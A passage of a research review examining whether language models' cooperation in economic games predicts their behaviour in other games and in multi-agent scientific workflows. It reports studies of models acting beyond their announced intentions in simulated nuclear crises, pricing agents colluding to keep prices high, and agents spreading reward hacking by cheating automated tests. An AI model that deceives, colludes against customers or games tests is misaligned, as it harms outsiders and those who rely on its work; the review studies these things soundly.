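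The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), though the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly outperformed the organizers' "rational agent" baseline. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 points when a scenario required them. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

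A low score is therefore weak evidence of selfishness. A player in a two-move game can cooperate without persuading anyone, but an agent that tries and fails to persuade its colleagues to strike may get the same result as one that never tried.

Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's models could do. Teams wrote their own code for memory, planning and calculation. Differences in this code led to different scores, so a single cooperation rate for Gemma 2 could not have predicted all of them.

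Several participants also reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to the public ones. If performance drops between two versions of the same scene, predicting behavior in such a scene from a payoff table leaves even more room for error.

### From prisoner's dilemmas to nuclear crises

Two studies by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne compare models from the same three developers in very different settings. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat. They told each model how likely the match was to end after each round and varied this probability between tournaments.

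| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs were again 3, 1, 5 and 0, and the last row is the only one where the chance of another round is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Gemini switched to defection there, as a player who responds to incentives would, while GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction. At a 10 percent chance of ending, their cooperation rates differed by only 2.4 points, so a single tournament at that setting would not have shown how differently they respond.

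Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models in the one tournament it played. After cooperating while its partner defected, it cooperated again 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for Gemini.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Payne rated the actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

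Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games. It usually kept its word when little was at stake, but 60 to 70 percent of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, and its median peak escalation level in those games was 175. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, where its median peak was 900. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

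Payne sees striking parallels with the models' earlier "personalities". Gemini was aggressive in both studies, and OpenAI's models often showed restraint that their opponents exploited. Claude fits less well, since a Claude model was the most forgiving in the tournaments but Payne calls the one in the crises a "calculating hawk". OpenAI's models also differed in how they reacted to a shorter future, with GPT-4o-mini becoming more cooperative when matches were likely to end soon and GPT-5.2 becoming far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

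No model appeared in both studies, so the differences could come from newer model versions as well as from the new setting. Claude Sonnet 4 allows a closer comparison, because a model of the same name followed a forgiving strategy in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Reading that strategy as a sign of general restraint would have led to a poor forecast of Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in the crises.

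That doesn't mean the model was inconsistent. The crises were contests with a winner and a loser, and the prompts described leaders who had much to lose by appearing weak. A concession might not have left both sides better off, the way mutual cooperation does in a prisoner's dilemma. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may account for some of GPT-5.2's change.

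### When agents cooperate at others' expense

A payoff table lists only the players' payoffs, but cooperation between players can hurt people outside the game. Suppose two sellers each pay $4 for a product and can charge $10 or $8. There are 100 customers, who all buy from the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices match. Each seller's profit depends on both prices, with the row seller's profit first:

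| | Other charges $10 | Other charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $10** | $300, $300 | $0, $400 |
| **Charge $8** | $400, $0 | $200, $200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperative move is to keep the price high. Two sellers that always charge $10 have a perfect cooperation rate, and their customers pay $200 more in total than if both charged $8. The threat of a price war can sustain this arrangement, just as the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the abstract game.

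Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models setting prices in simulated markets quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Concern about price wars was one of the causes, and apparently harmless phrases in the prompt substantially affected how high prices went. The August 2026 version of the study extends the results to auctions.

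Agents can also avoid competition by dividing a market among themselves, as the models in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) did when they decided how much of several products to sell. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this worries regulators because automated sellers may keep prices high even if the firms never communicate directly. A company whose agents share a computing budget would want each agent to limit its use when the others do, but the same tendency in competing sellers could harm customers.

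Agents that work for the same employer can also pick up harmful behavior from one another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines this using problems graded by automated tests. Reward hacking here means passing the tests by cheating instead of solving the problem. Some agents worked alone, with or without an example of a successful cheat. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and, after each round, saw which of their teammates' submissions had passed.

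Agents that rarely cheated alone often did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and cheating spread through groups. Testing each agent separately would therefore have underestimated how much the team would cheat. A prisoner's dilemma would also have missed the problem, because the main victim is the person who relies on the work, who is not one of the players.

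## Whether play in one game predicts play in another

Two simple games differ much less than a game and office work do, so predicting a model's choices from one game to another is easier than predicting its behavior at work. If a model's choices in one simple game don't predict its choices in another, anyone who expects them to predict its behavior at work needs separate evidence.

### Consistency in people

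People are fairly consistent across games. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported in 2014 that people who cooperated more in one game also tended to cooperate more in others, and that this tendency was stable over time. They called it the "cooperative phenotype". *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports the same pattern in more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, each participant made decisions in ten situations that tested, among other things, generosity, trust, fairness, coordination and willingness to punish. Participants tended to behave consistently, and different aspects of cooperativeness were correlated.

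A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to predict what one person will do. In a sample of 7,000, even a correlation of 0.03 would be significant, but it would explain only about a tenth of a percent of the variation between people.

Researchers who study language models can collect as many decisions as they like, but only from a few models. So they often create variation by instructing one model to value different things or by training it on different games.

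### What a model values and how well it chooses

DeepSeek-V3's results in the prisoner's dilemma and GovSim suggest that the same aim can produce very different cooperation rates. To predict one rate from the other, a researcher has to estimate the aim. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the aims of three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

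Each game pairs a model with a programmed partner for one to five rounds. Both players receive 10 tokens every round and choose a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, this number is a contribution that benefits both players. In the collective-risk game, it goes toward a threshold, and if the two contributions fall short, both players may lose part of what they kept. In the shared-resource game, it is the effort a player puts into harvesting a stock, and each unit of effort earns less as total effort grows. Choices can also help or harm the environment by an amount given in the prompt separately from the tokens.

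The researchers assume that a model assigns each result a value

*U* = [*m*((1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*) − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*] / 10.

*X* and *Y* are the tokens that the model and its partner end up with, and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* are for money, inequality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The share *a* divides the weight on money between the players, from 0, where only the model's own tokens count, to 1, where only the partner's do. A gap in earnings counts against a result when *q* is positive and in its favor when *q* is negative.

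Suppose each token contributed to the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.7 to the partner. If only money matters, contributing one token changes the weighted sum of the two players' payoffs by −0.4(1 − *a*) + 0.7*a*, where *a* is the weight on the partner's payoff. This change is positive when *a* is above about 0.36, so a model that values both players' tokens equally should contribute everything, and a selfish one should contribute nothing in a single round. One version of the game shows only whether a model's *a* is above or below about 0.36. Abels and colleagues used 500 versions of each game, with different returns, numbers of rounds, starting gaps and environmental effects.

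Models won't follow such a formula perfectly, so the researchers also estimate how much less a model values later rounds, how consistently it picks the option with the highest value, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice. Two more numbers are the chance ω that it considers only the current round and the chance ε that it picks one of the 11 options at random. The probability of a given choice is then

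(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*p*₁ + ω*p*₂] + ε/11,

where *p*₁ is the probability of that choice when the model looks ahead and *p*₂ is the probability when it does not.

These extra numbers matter because a low contribution can have several causes. Take a two-round game with the returns above and a partner that copies the model's last choice. A token contributed in round one costs the model 0.4 tokens at first, but it also makes the partner contribute one more token in round two, which gives the model 0.7. Three kinds of player would contribute as follows:

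| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, looks ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |
| Values both players' tokens equally | 10 | 10 |

A selfish player that looks ahead would contribute 10 in round one, so selfishness alone doesn't explain a contribution of 0. The model may be ignoring the next round, may value a token in the next round at less than 57 percent of a token now, or may have chosen at random. Round two is the last round, so a 0 there is better evidence of selfishness.

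### One-off choices and play in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 tests of one-off choices, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving up tokens to help the environment. Researchers trust many of these tests when people take them because the scores predict what people do when their choices have real payoffs.

The tests predicted play in the games much less well for language models. When the prompt didn't tell them what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the recipient's tokens in the tests. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's tokens. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the tests, and little weight to inequality in either.

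In the final round of every game, all three models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Poor planning can't explain this gap, because there is nothing left to plan for in that round. Another possible explanation is that the partner looks like a program with no interests of its own, because the game prompt spells out the rule it follows.

A cooperation rate could have hidden this difference. Suppose the two players in the collective-risk game are 3 tokens short of the threshold, and falling short brings a 50 percent chance of losing everything they kept that round. A player with 10 tokens who contributes nothing keeps 5 on average, while one who covers the shortfall is certain to keep 7. A selfish player would therefore cover it, which looks cooperative because it also protects the partner.

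### Using one game to forecast another

To test whether behavior carries over between games, Abels and colleagues fitted all of these numbers to a model's choices in one game, then used them unchanged to predict its choices in each of the other two. This time the prompt told the models what to value, in 23 versions that ranged from caring only about one's own payoff to balancing several aims. There were 18 comparisons, since each of the three models had six ways to go from one game to another. The benchmark was a simulated player that followed the same instructions almost perfectly.

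| Measure | Forecast from another game, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Whether the most likely choice was correct | As good or better in 15 of 18 comparisons |
| Probability given to the actual choice | Better in all 18 |
| Distance between predicted and actual choices, weighted by probability | Better in all 18 |
| Whether stated probabilities matched actual frequencies | Better except from the shared-resource game to the public goods game |
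| Payoffs and environmental effects of the predicted choices | Mixed, but usually better |

Three forecasts failed on the first measure, each by a modest margin: both forecasts of Qwen's play in the shared-resource game, and the forecast of Muse's play in the public goods game from its play in the shared-resource game.

Play in the collective-risk game predicted play in the other two games better than they predicted each other, for all three models and on every measure. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the collective-risk game shares features with both. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and restraint can prevent a collective loss, as in the shared-resource game.

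Comparing forecasts on probabilities puts the benchmark at a disadvantage, because it is nearly certain of every choice and the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecast that gives the actual choice a probability of 0.1 percent gets a penalty of 6.9, while guessing evenly among the 11 options gets 2.4. Comparing how many choices each predicts correctly is fairer, because a forecast gains nothing from being less certain.

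The instructions probably account for much of the success of the predictions. Both games used the same instructions in their prompts, and a model told to care only about its own payoff will probably contribute little in many games. The results are useful for a company that will give its agents similar instructions in a new setting. They are weaker evidence that models have stable tendencies of their own, because the averages leave out the runs without such instructions.

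Even explicit instructions had different effects in different games. When the prompt told models to care only about the environment, their choices implied an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game, and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. A company that tested this instruction only in the collective-risk game would have greatly overestimated the models' concern for the environment in the shared-resource game.

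The experiment removed a major source of uncertainty by telling the models the fixed rules their partners followed. Forecasting a model's play with an unknown partner would also require estimating what the model expects that partner to do. Each game had only one description, so the experiment did not test whether the forecasts hold when the wording or format changes.

### Forecasts from a few scenarios

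Fitting a detailed model of behavior to hundreds of games is slow, but a much smaller sample may be enough for a rough forecast. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Their forecasting method needs only five to ten calibration scenarios. It reached an *R*² of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best when predicting behavior that the researchers had not used to make the forecast.

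*R*² compares a forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to predict the average every time:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect forecast has an *R*² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an *R*² of 0. If a model's cooperation rates vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an *R*² of 0.51 corresponds to a typical error of 30 × √0.49 = 21 points, and an *R*² of 0.70 to about 16 points. When the forecast is 60 percent cooperation, the actual rate could easily be 40 or 80 percent. Forecasts this accurate could help a company decide which situations to test more closely, but they would be a poor basis for leaving an agent unsupervised.

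The difficulty of a forecast also depends on how similar the held-out behavior is to the behavior used for calibration. Play in one set of prisoner's dilemmas is a better guide to play in a prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs than to play in a game with different incentives. Za and colleagues studied only decisions in game-theoretic scenarios, so their *R*² applies to forecasts within that group and may not hold for a task with tools and open conversation.

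A few scenarios can reveal a lot about a model's *a* because each choice puts a bound on it. In the one-round public goods game above, the choice shows whether *a* is above or below 0.36. Nine versions with cutoffs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 would narrow *a* down to a range of 0.1 if the model chose consistently and the formula included everything that affected its choices. If the model also responded to the wording or to its partner's identity, the same nine choices would give a precise but wrong estimate.

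Za and colleagues found one case where identity mattered less than it appeared to. When a partner's choices were correlated with their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. This fits Kundu and colleagues' results on stated similarity. Predicting cross-play from self-play may therefore depend on how closely a model expects its partner's choices to match its own.

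However, a company has to calibrate each model separately, because the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families.

### Training on one game and testing on another

*Transfer* can also mean that learning one game changes how a model plays another. Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, trained 49 small open models on 15 games, one game at a time, to choose each option as often as the game's Nash equilibrium requires. They then measured whether each model had moved closer to the equilibrium in the other 14 games. For each pair of games, the score was

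log[(error before training + 0.003) / (error after training + 0.003)],

where the error is the average squared difference between the model's choice probabilities and the equilibrium's. If the error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the score is about 0.66. A negative score means that training on one game made play in the other worse.

Differences between pairs of games explained 77.1 percent of the variance in these scores, and differences between language models explained 2.8 percent. The remaining 20.1 percent came from particular models responding differently to particular pairs.

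Models could still differ widely in how much they cooperate, because the study measured change and trained every model toward the same target. Two models with very different cooperation rates could both move closer to the equilibrium after training on one game and further from it after training on another. The pair of games would then explain most of the variance even though the models had started far apart. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and came from families including GPT-2 and Pythia.

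Some of the differences between pairs are easy to understand. Three of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, have an option that pays more whatever the other player does, and in all three that option is to defect. Training on any one of them greatly improved play in the other two. In a fourth game, *harmony*, the option that always pays more is to cooperate. These example payoffs fit the four games:

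| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Defect |
| Compromise | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Defect |
| Harmony | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Cooperate |

There was no meaningful transfer between harmony and the other three games. If the models had learned to pick whichever option always gives the higher payoff, training on the prisoner's dilemma would have helped them in harmony too. They apparently learned something narrower, such as picking the option that can leave them ahead of the other player, which means defecting in all four games.

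Defecting also has different consequences in deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock, both players earn more when both defect than when both cooperate, so a model that defects is not harming its partner as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperation rate averaged over the two games would count both choices as equally uncooperative.

Caiata and colleagues could predict part of the transfer from two properties of each game: how much the equilibrium requires players to randomize, and how much a player's best choice depends on the other player's move. These properties improved predictions even for games not used to fit the prediction formula. But the harmony game and the prisoner's dilemma have the same values on both properties, so they can't predict that training on one game doesn't help with the other.

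### Why the findings differ

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that differences in behavior depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the prompt. It used two nearly identical versions of a game in which models took turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a resource or pass. If nobody took it, each player got nothing in one version and half the resource in the other.

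This result is compatible with the 77.1 percent that Caiata and colleagues attribute to the pair of games. One study measured how often models took the resource in two versions of one game, while the other measured how training changed play across 15 games, some with opposite equilibria. Games that are more similar can cause less variation, which leaves a larger share to the model. Neither percentage would apply to a different collection of games.

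The payoffs affected play even in the two similar versions. GPT-5.1, the most cooperative model, always passed when the players would split the resource at the end. When they would get nothing at the end, it became much more likely to take the resource in the second half of the game, a change that its play in the first version would not have shown.

Abels and colleagues forecast models' play in one game better from their play in another game than from one-off tests, although both were supposed to measure the same preferences. In the game-to-game forecasts, the model, instructions and prompt style stayed the same, and the models knew their partners' rules. A company that wants to use a game to forecast behavior in another setting should keep as many of these conditions constant as it can, and choose a game with the same trade-offs as that setting.

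None of these four studies establishes that the ranking of models in one game carries over to another. Abels and colleagues tested only three models, and Caiata and colleagues measured changes under training instead of ordinary play. Affonso compared more models and found that those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. A company choosing a model to negotiate with suppliers would therefore learn little from the model's cooperation rate about how much it would demand.

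## Whether game scores predict how teams of agents work

Tests that predict play in one game from play in another leave out the tools, long tasks and specialized teammates that agents have at work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) included all three in the most direct test so far, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They measured how language models played six games, then had teams of the same models analyze data and write scientific reports. They conclude that a model's cooperative profile, its set of average scores across the games, predicts how good the reports are, even after accounting for general ability.

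The first version of the study, from April 2026, covers 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They come from ten model families and range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. An October revision expands the study to 41 models and 17,388 runs of the scientific task. Neither version includes the closed models that most companies use.

### Six games for two groups

Ten players, in two groups of five, took part in each game. In the default setup, each model played every game 50 times.

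| Game | Choice | Payoff | Score in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10 | Twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus one's own effort | Average effort |
| Shared pool | Take 0 to 10 of 100 tokens | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what is left | Average taken |
| Shared pool with penalties | The same, then pay 1 token to cost a group member 2 | The same, minus penalties paid and received | Average taken |
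| Collective risk | Contribute 0 to 10 in each round | Savings, with a 50% chance of losing them if contributions stay below 100 | Average contribution |
| Public goods | Split 10 tokens between oneself, one's group and everyone | Tokens kept, plus a share of each pot | Average given to one's group |
| O-Ring | Withdraw 0 to 10 units from a pool of 200 | 20 if both groups produce enough, minus units withdrawn | Average withdrawal |

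The weakest-link game is a coordination game much like the stag hunt. If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 10, and a player who drops to 9 earns 9. The shared pool is a social dilemma. Taking a token nets the player 0.7 tokens after their share of the lost regrowth, but the other nine lose 2.7 in total.

### Four teams and one report

In the scientific task, a data team described a dataset, a second team built a statistical model, a third evaluated it, and a fourth wrote the report. Each team had two or three agents with different jobs. The teams passed files to one another and could send messages or ask an earlier team to redo its work. The datasets were artificial, so the researchers knew what the correct findings were.

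All four teams shared one budget, between $0.50 and $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. Their prompts included a warning that the project would fail if the money ran out before the report was complete. Depending on the condition, agents saw the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or nothing.

GPT-5.4 Mini graded the reports. *Completeness* measures how many of seven expected sections have real content. *Quality* covers methods, numerical results, statistical tests and use of the other teams' work. *Accuracy* measures whether the report contains the patterns that the researchers had put into the data. GPT-5.4 Mini's grades correlated with those of a second judge, from Google, at 0.88 for quality, 0.83 for completeness and 0.59 for accuracy. Two human experts also graded 50 reports, and its grades differed from theirs by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

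### The statistical model

A model's average over 50 games is only an estimate of how it usually plays. The first level of the statistical model allows for this by treating each observed average *ȳ* as a draw from a bell curve:

*ȳ* ~ N(θ, SE²).

Here θ is the average the model would approach if it played forever, and SE is the standard error of the observed average. The method pulls imprecise averages toward the mean across all models.

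The second level uses the six values of θ to predict *y*, the grade a model's reports receive under one set of conditions:

*y* = α + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β₆θ₆ + *c* + *e*.

The intercept α is a starting value. Each β is the change in the grade when a model's score in the corresponding game is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same. The term *c* adds the effects of the scientific task, budget, team size and other conditions, and of four characteristics of the model: its size, whether it reasons before answering, and its scores on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and IFEval (a test of following instructions). The error *e* covers everything else.

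### Which scores predicted better reports

The table gives the β coefficients from the April version, which used 34 models and 1,462 combinations of model and conditions, with five runs planned per combination. Grades range from 0 to 1. Parentheses mark coefficients whose 95 percent interval includes zero.

| Higher score in | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (more effort) | +0.048 | +0.091 | +0.150 |
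| Collective risk (more contributed) | (0.000) | +0.012 | (−0.004) |
| O-Ring (more withdrawn) | −0.008 | −0.146 | −0.216 |
| Shared pool (more taken) | (−0.022) | +0.827 | +0.748 |
| Shared pool with penalties (more taken) | (−0.006) | −0.632 | −0.578 |
| Public goods (more given to group) | −0.041 | +0.321 | (+0.001) |

Only effort in the weakest-link game and withdrawals in the O-Ring game are each associated with all three grades in the same direction, with intervals that exclude zero. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy. Neither of the two games about contributing supports the claim in Kumar and colleagues' introduction that models contributing more to collective goods produce more accurate reports.

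The shared-pool results are even harder to interpret as a benefit of cooperation. Taking more tokens, the selfish choice, goes with much better quality and completeness in the basic game and much worse in the version with penalties. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models that take more resources produce more work, while those that keep taking despite the penalties are insensitive to rules. But a coefficient of 0.827 means that a difference of one standard deviation in how a model plays a short game goes with a difference of 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is implausibly large.

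The two coefficients may instead arise because the games are similar. If models that take more in one version usually take more in the other, a regression can't easily separate the two effects and can give them large opposite values. Neither coefficient is safe to interpret without the other. For example, a model one standard deviation higher in both games would have a predicted quality only 0.827 − 0.632 = 0.195 higher.

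In the April version, Kumar and colleagues report that the workflow takes up to 44 times as long as the games and uses up to 27 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In the revision, these figures rise to 67 and 38. They also estimate that about 20 simulations are enough to measure a model's play, using under 1,000 tokens. That token count seems too low, because 20 simulations with ten players and three rounds contain 600 decisions. Even at 10 tokens each, the answers would take 6,000 tokens per game, before counting the prompts. A single run of the scientific task, however, used between 67,000 and 481,000 tokens in the April version, depending on the model.

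### When withdrawing less is not more cooperative

The O-Ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A group's output depends on multiplying its members' contributions, so one weak member can ruin the work of the rest. If *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the members' withdrawals, the group produces

1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (*w*₁/10) × (*w*₂/10) × … × (*w*₅/10).

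Both groups have to produce at least 50 for anyone to be paid. If all ten players withdraw 5 units each, 150 of the 200 units remain, and each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ = 23.4, less than half of what it needs. If they withdraw 6 each, each group produces 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.6⁵ = 54.4, which is enough.

| Each player withdraws | Output per group | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
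| 5 | 23.4 | −5 |
| 6 | 54.4 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

The best equal withdrawal is therefore 6, as Kumar and colleagues' summary of the games states. If one player withdraws 5 while the other nine withdraw 6, the system fails. But a single coefficient for average withdrawal treats a model's reduction from 6 to 5 the same as one from 10 to 9.

Kumar and colleagues describe the negative O-Ring coefficients as evidence that models which withdraw from team production do worse. This confuses two meanings of "withdraw". In the game, players withdraw units to invest in the group's output, so a player who doesn't want to contribute withdraws zero. The coefficients might mean that less wasteful models write better reports, or that models which underinvest do. Scoring each model by how far its withdrawals are from 6 units, separately for those above and below, would help distinguish these explanations.

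The collective-risk score has a similar problem. With ten players and ten rounds, each player needs to contribute only 1 token per round to reach 100, but several small models contributed between 8.7 and 9.8. The same models took nearly the maximum from the shared pool and chose nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game. They seem to pick large numbers in general, which looks generous in the collective-risk game but greedy in the shared-pool game.

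### Too much confidence from too few models

Each model in the regression has about 43 sets of conditions, and its six game scores are identical in all of them. Suppose a model is bad at calling tools. All 43 of its grades will suffer for the same reason, but the regression treats them as 43 separate pieces of evidence about its game scores. The usual remedy is to add a model-level error *u*, which takes one value for each model:

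*y* = α + β₁θ₁ + … + β₆θ₆ + *c* + *u* + *e*.

Kumar and colleagues' outcome equation has no such term, so its intervals are probably too narrow. A standard approximation for the correction is to multiply the width of each interval by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of observations per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that lies between models. With *m* = 43 and ρ = 0.1, the intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide. The weakest-link coefficient for accuracy would still exclude zero, at roughly 0.048 ± 0.027, but the one for completeness would become 0.150 ± 0.159. If ρ were 0.4, the intervals would be 4.2 times as wide and the link with accuracy would be uncertain too. The O-Ring results for quality and completeness would survive even that correction, though what they mean is less clear.

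Models very likely differ in ways that the game scores do not capture. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied recordings of real agent runs from 80 models, including closed frontier ones. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, they found stable differences in how much models plan and how they use language. They included an error term for each model and call it essential, because without it the traits of a model that dominates one piece of software could be mistaken for effects of the software. They excluded runs with several agents, so their results do not show whether models also have stable differences in how they cooperate.

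Many of the 34 models are also closely related. Twelve are versions of Qwen, and some pairs are the same model with reasoning on and off. The regression estimates the effects of six game scores and four other model characteristics from this group.

The two levels of the statistical model are fitted together, so report grades can shift the estimates of how language models play. Kumar and colleagues count this as an advantage. But because the statistical model has no error term for each language model, small shifts in θ, the estimated play, can account for differences in report quality that such a term would otherwise absorb. With a coefficient of 0.827, shifting a language model's estimated play by a tenth of a standard deviation changes its predicted quality by 0.08.

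### Ability as a rival explanation

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could drive both the game scores and the grades, and they describe their findings as associations rather than causal effects. They nevertheless conclude that cooperative disposition cannot be reduced to general ability.

Their controls are too limited to establish that. Neither benchmark in the April version tests whether a model can write working code, use tools over many steps or recover from an error, all of which the scientific task requires. The revision adds a mathematics test, but that doesn't measure these skills either. Oddly, a higher MMLU-Pro score predicts lower quality and completeness, probably because it overlaps with the other measures. A better control would be to have each model do the whole scientific task alone, then check whether the game scores predict how much better or worse it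 does in a team.

A company that wants to know whether an agent will leave resources for others needs to know whether a game score reflects ability or cooperation. A capable but selfish model could write excellent reports as long as nothing it wanted for itself conflicted with the team's goal. If the company only wants good reports, the distinction may not matter, as long as the forecast works for models that were not used to fit it.

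### Little to gain by being selfish

The scientific task gave agents few such conflicts, because everyone worked toward the same report and no agent had a private payoff. The shared budget, which could have created a conflict between teams, was rarely tight. At the prices Kumar and colleagues charged, $0.0005 per thousand tokens read and $0.003 per thousand written, a typical model in the April version spent about 14 cents per run. The most expensive, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, averaged 43 cents, below the smallest budget of 50 cents. Some runs would have cost more than average, but raising the budget had no clear effect on accuracy, quality or completeness.

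A good report therefore isn't evidence that an agent gave something up for others, or even clear evidence that the agents coordinated. *Beyond Task Success* makes the second point about a cooperative cooking game by adding kitchens where either agent can complete the task alone. Besides success, it measures whether agents avoid duplicating work, respond promptly, send useful signals and adapt to a different partner.

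In the revision, Kumar and colleagues looked for cooperation in the teams' language by counting words and phrases associated with themes such as deference, reciprocity and claiming credit. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the nine themes was reliably related to how close a model's game play was to the Pareto optimum. Cooperative language appeared 22 times per thousand words and self-interested language 0.2 times, as one might expect from teams with little to compete over. Word counts can miss subtler differences, but the null result doesn't support the idea that cooperative play in games carries over to teamwork.

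### Better play without better reports

Besides comparing models, the study prompted agents in some runs to think about what others know, want and expect, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. This moved play in the games closer to the Pareto optimum by 3.8 percent of its distance from the Nash equilibrium. In the scientific task, the same kind of prompt had no clear effect on accuracy, quality or completeness and did not change how work passed between teams.

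This is the closest the study comes to testing whether a change that makes models more cooperative in games also makes them more cooperative at work. The improvement in the games was small, so a matching improvement in the reports could have been too small to detect. The agents also already shared a goal, so the prompt may have had nothing to improve. Either way, a company could not have relied on the better game results to choose its prompt.

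Another method did help in both settings. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multiagent Coordination*, agents tracked how trustworthy and how skilled each partner seemed. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this reduced lost payoffs in economic games by 45 to 77 percent and improved performance on more complex team tasks by 3 to 29 percent. The size of the improvement in the games would have been a poor guide to its size in the team tasks, and the two percentages also measure different things.

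### The same question about people

Economists have long asked whether games predict what people do elsewhere. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared participants' choices in several games with their social behavior in the field and their reports of past behavior. The games explained neither well. The 2019 journal version adds a review of earlier research, which found that only 39.7 percent of the correlations between games and field behavior were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14.

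A correlation of 0.14 means behavior in the game explains about 2 percent of the variation in field behavior. If both measures follow a bell curve, whichever of two people cooperated more in the game would also cooperate more in the field about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

This result gives some reason to doubt that game scores predict language models' other behavior, but it doesn't settle the question. A person usually plays a game once or a few times, and the resulting noise weakens any correlation with other behavior. Researchers can run a language model thousands of times and average out the noise. They can also give it the same instructions in both settings, whereas they can't control a person's private goals. On the other hand, GPT-5.2's behavior changed by 75 percentage points when someone turned a paragraph into a list, and a person's behavior is unlikely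 to change that much for the same reason.

### What remains untested

No independent replication of Kumar and colleagues' study appears to have come out by early December 2026. No one seems to have run a large set of closed frontier models through both matrix games and a work task with matching incentives, either. Huynh and colleagues included closed models, but only in a game.

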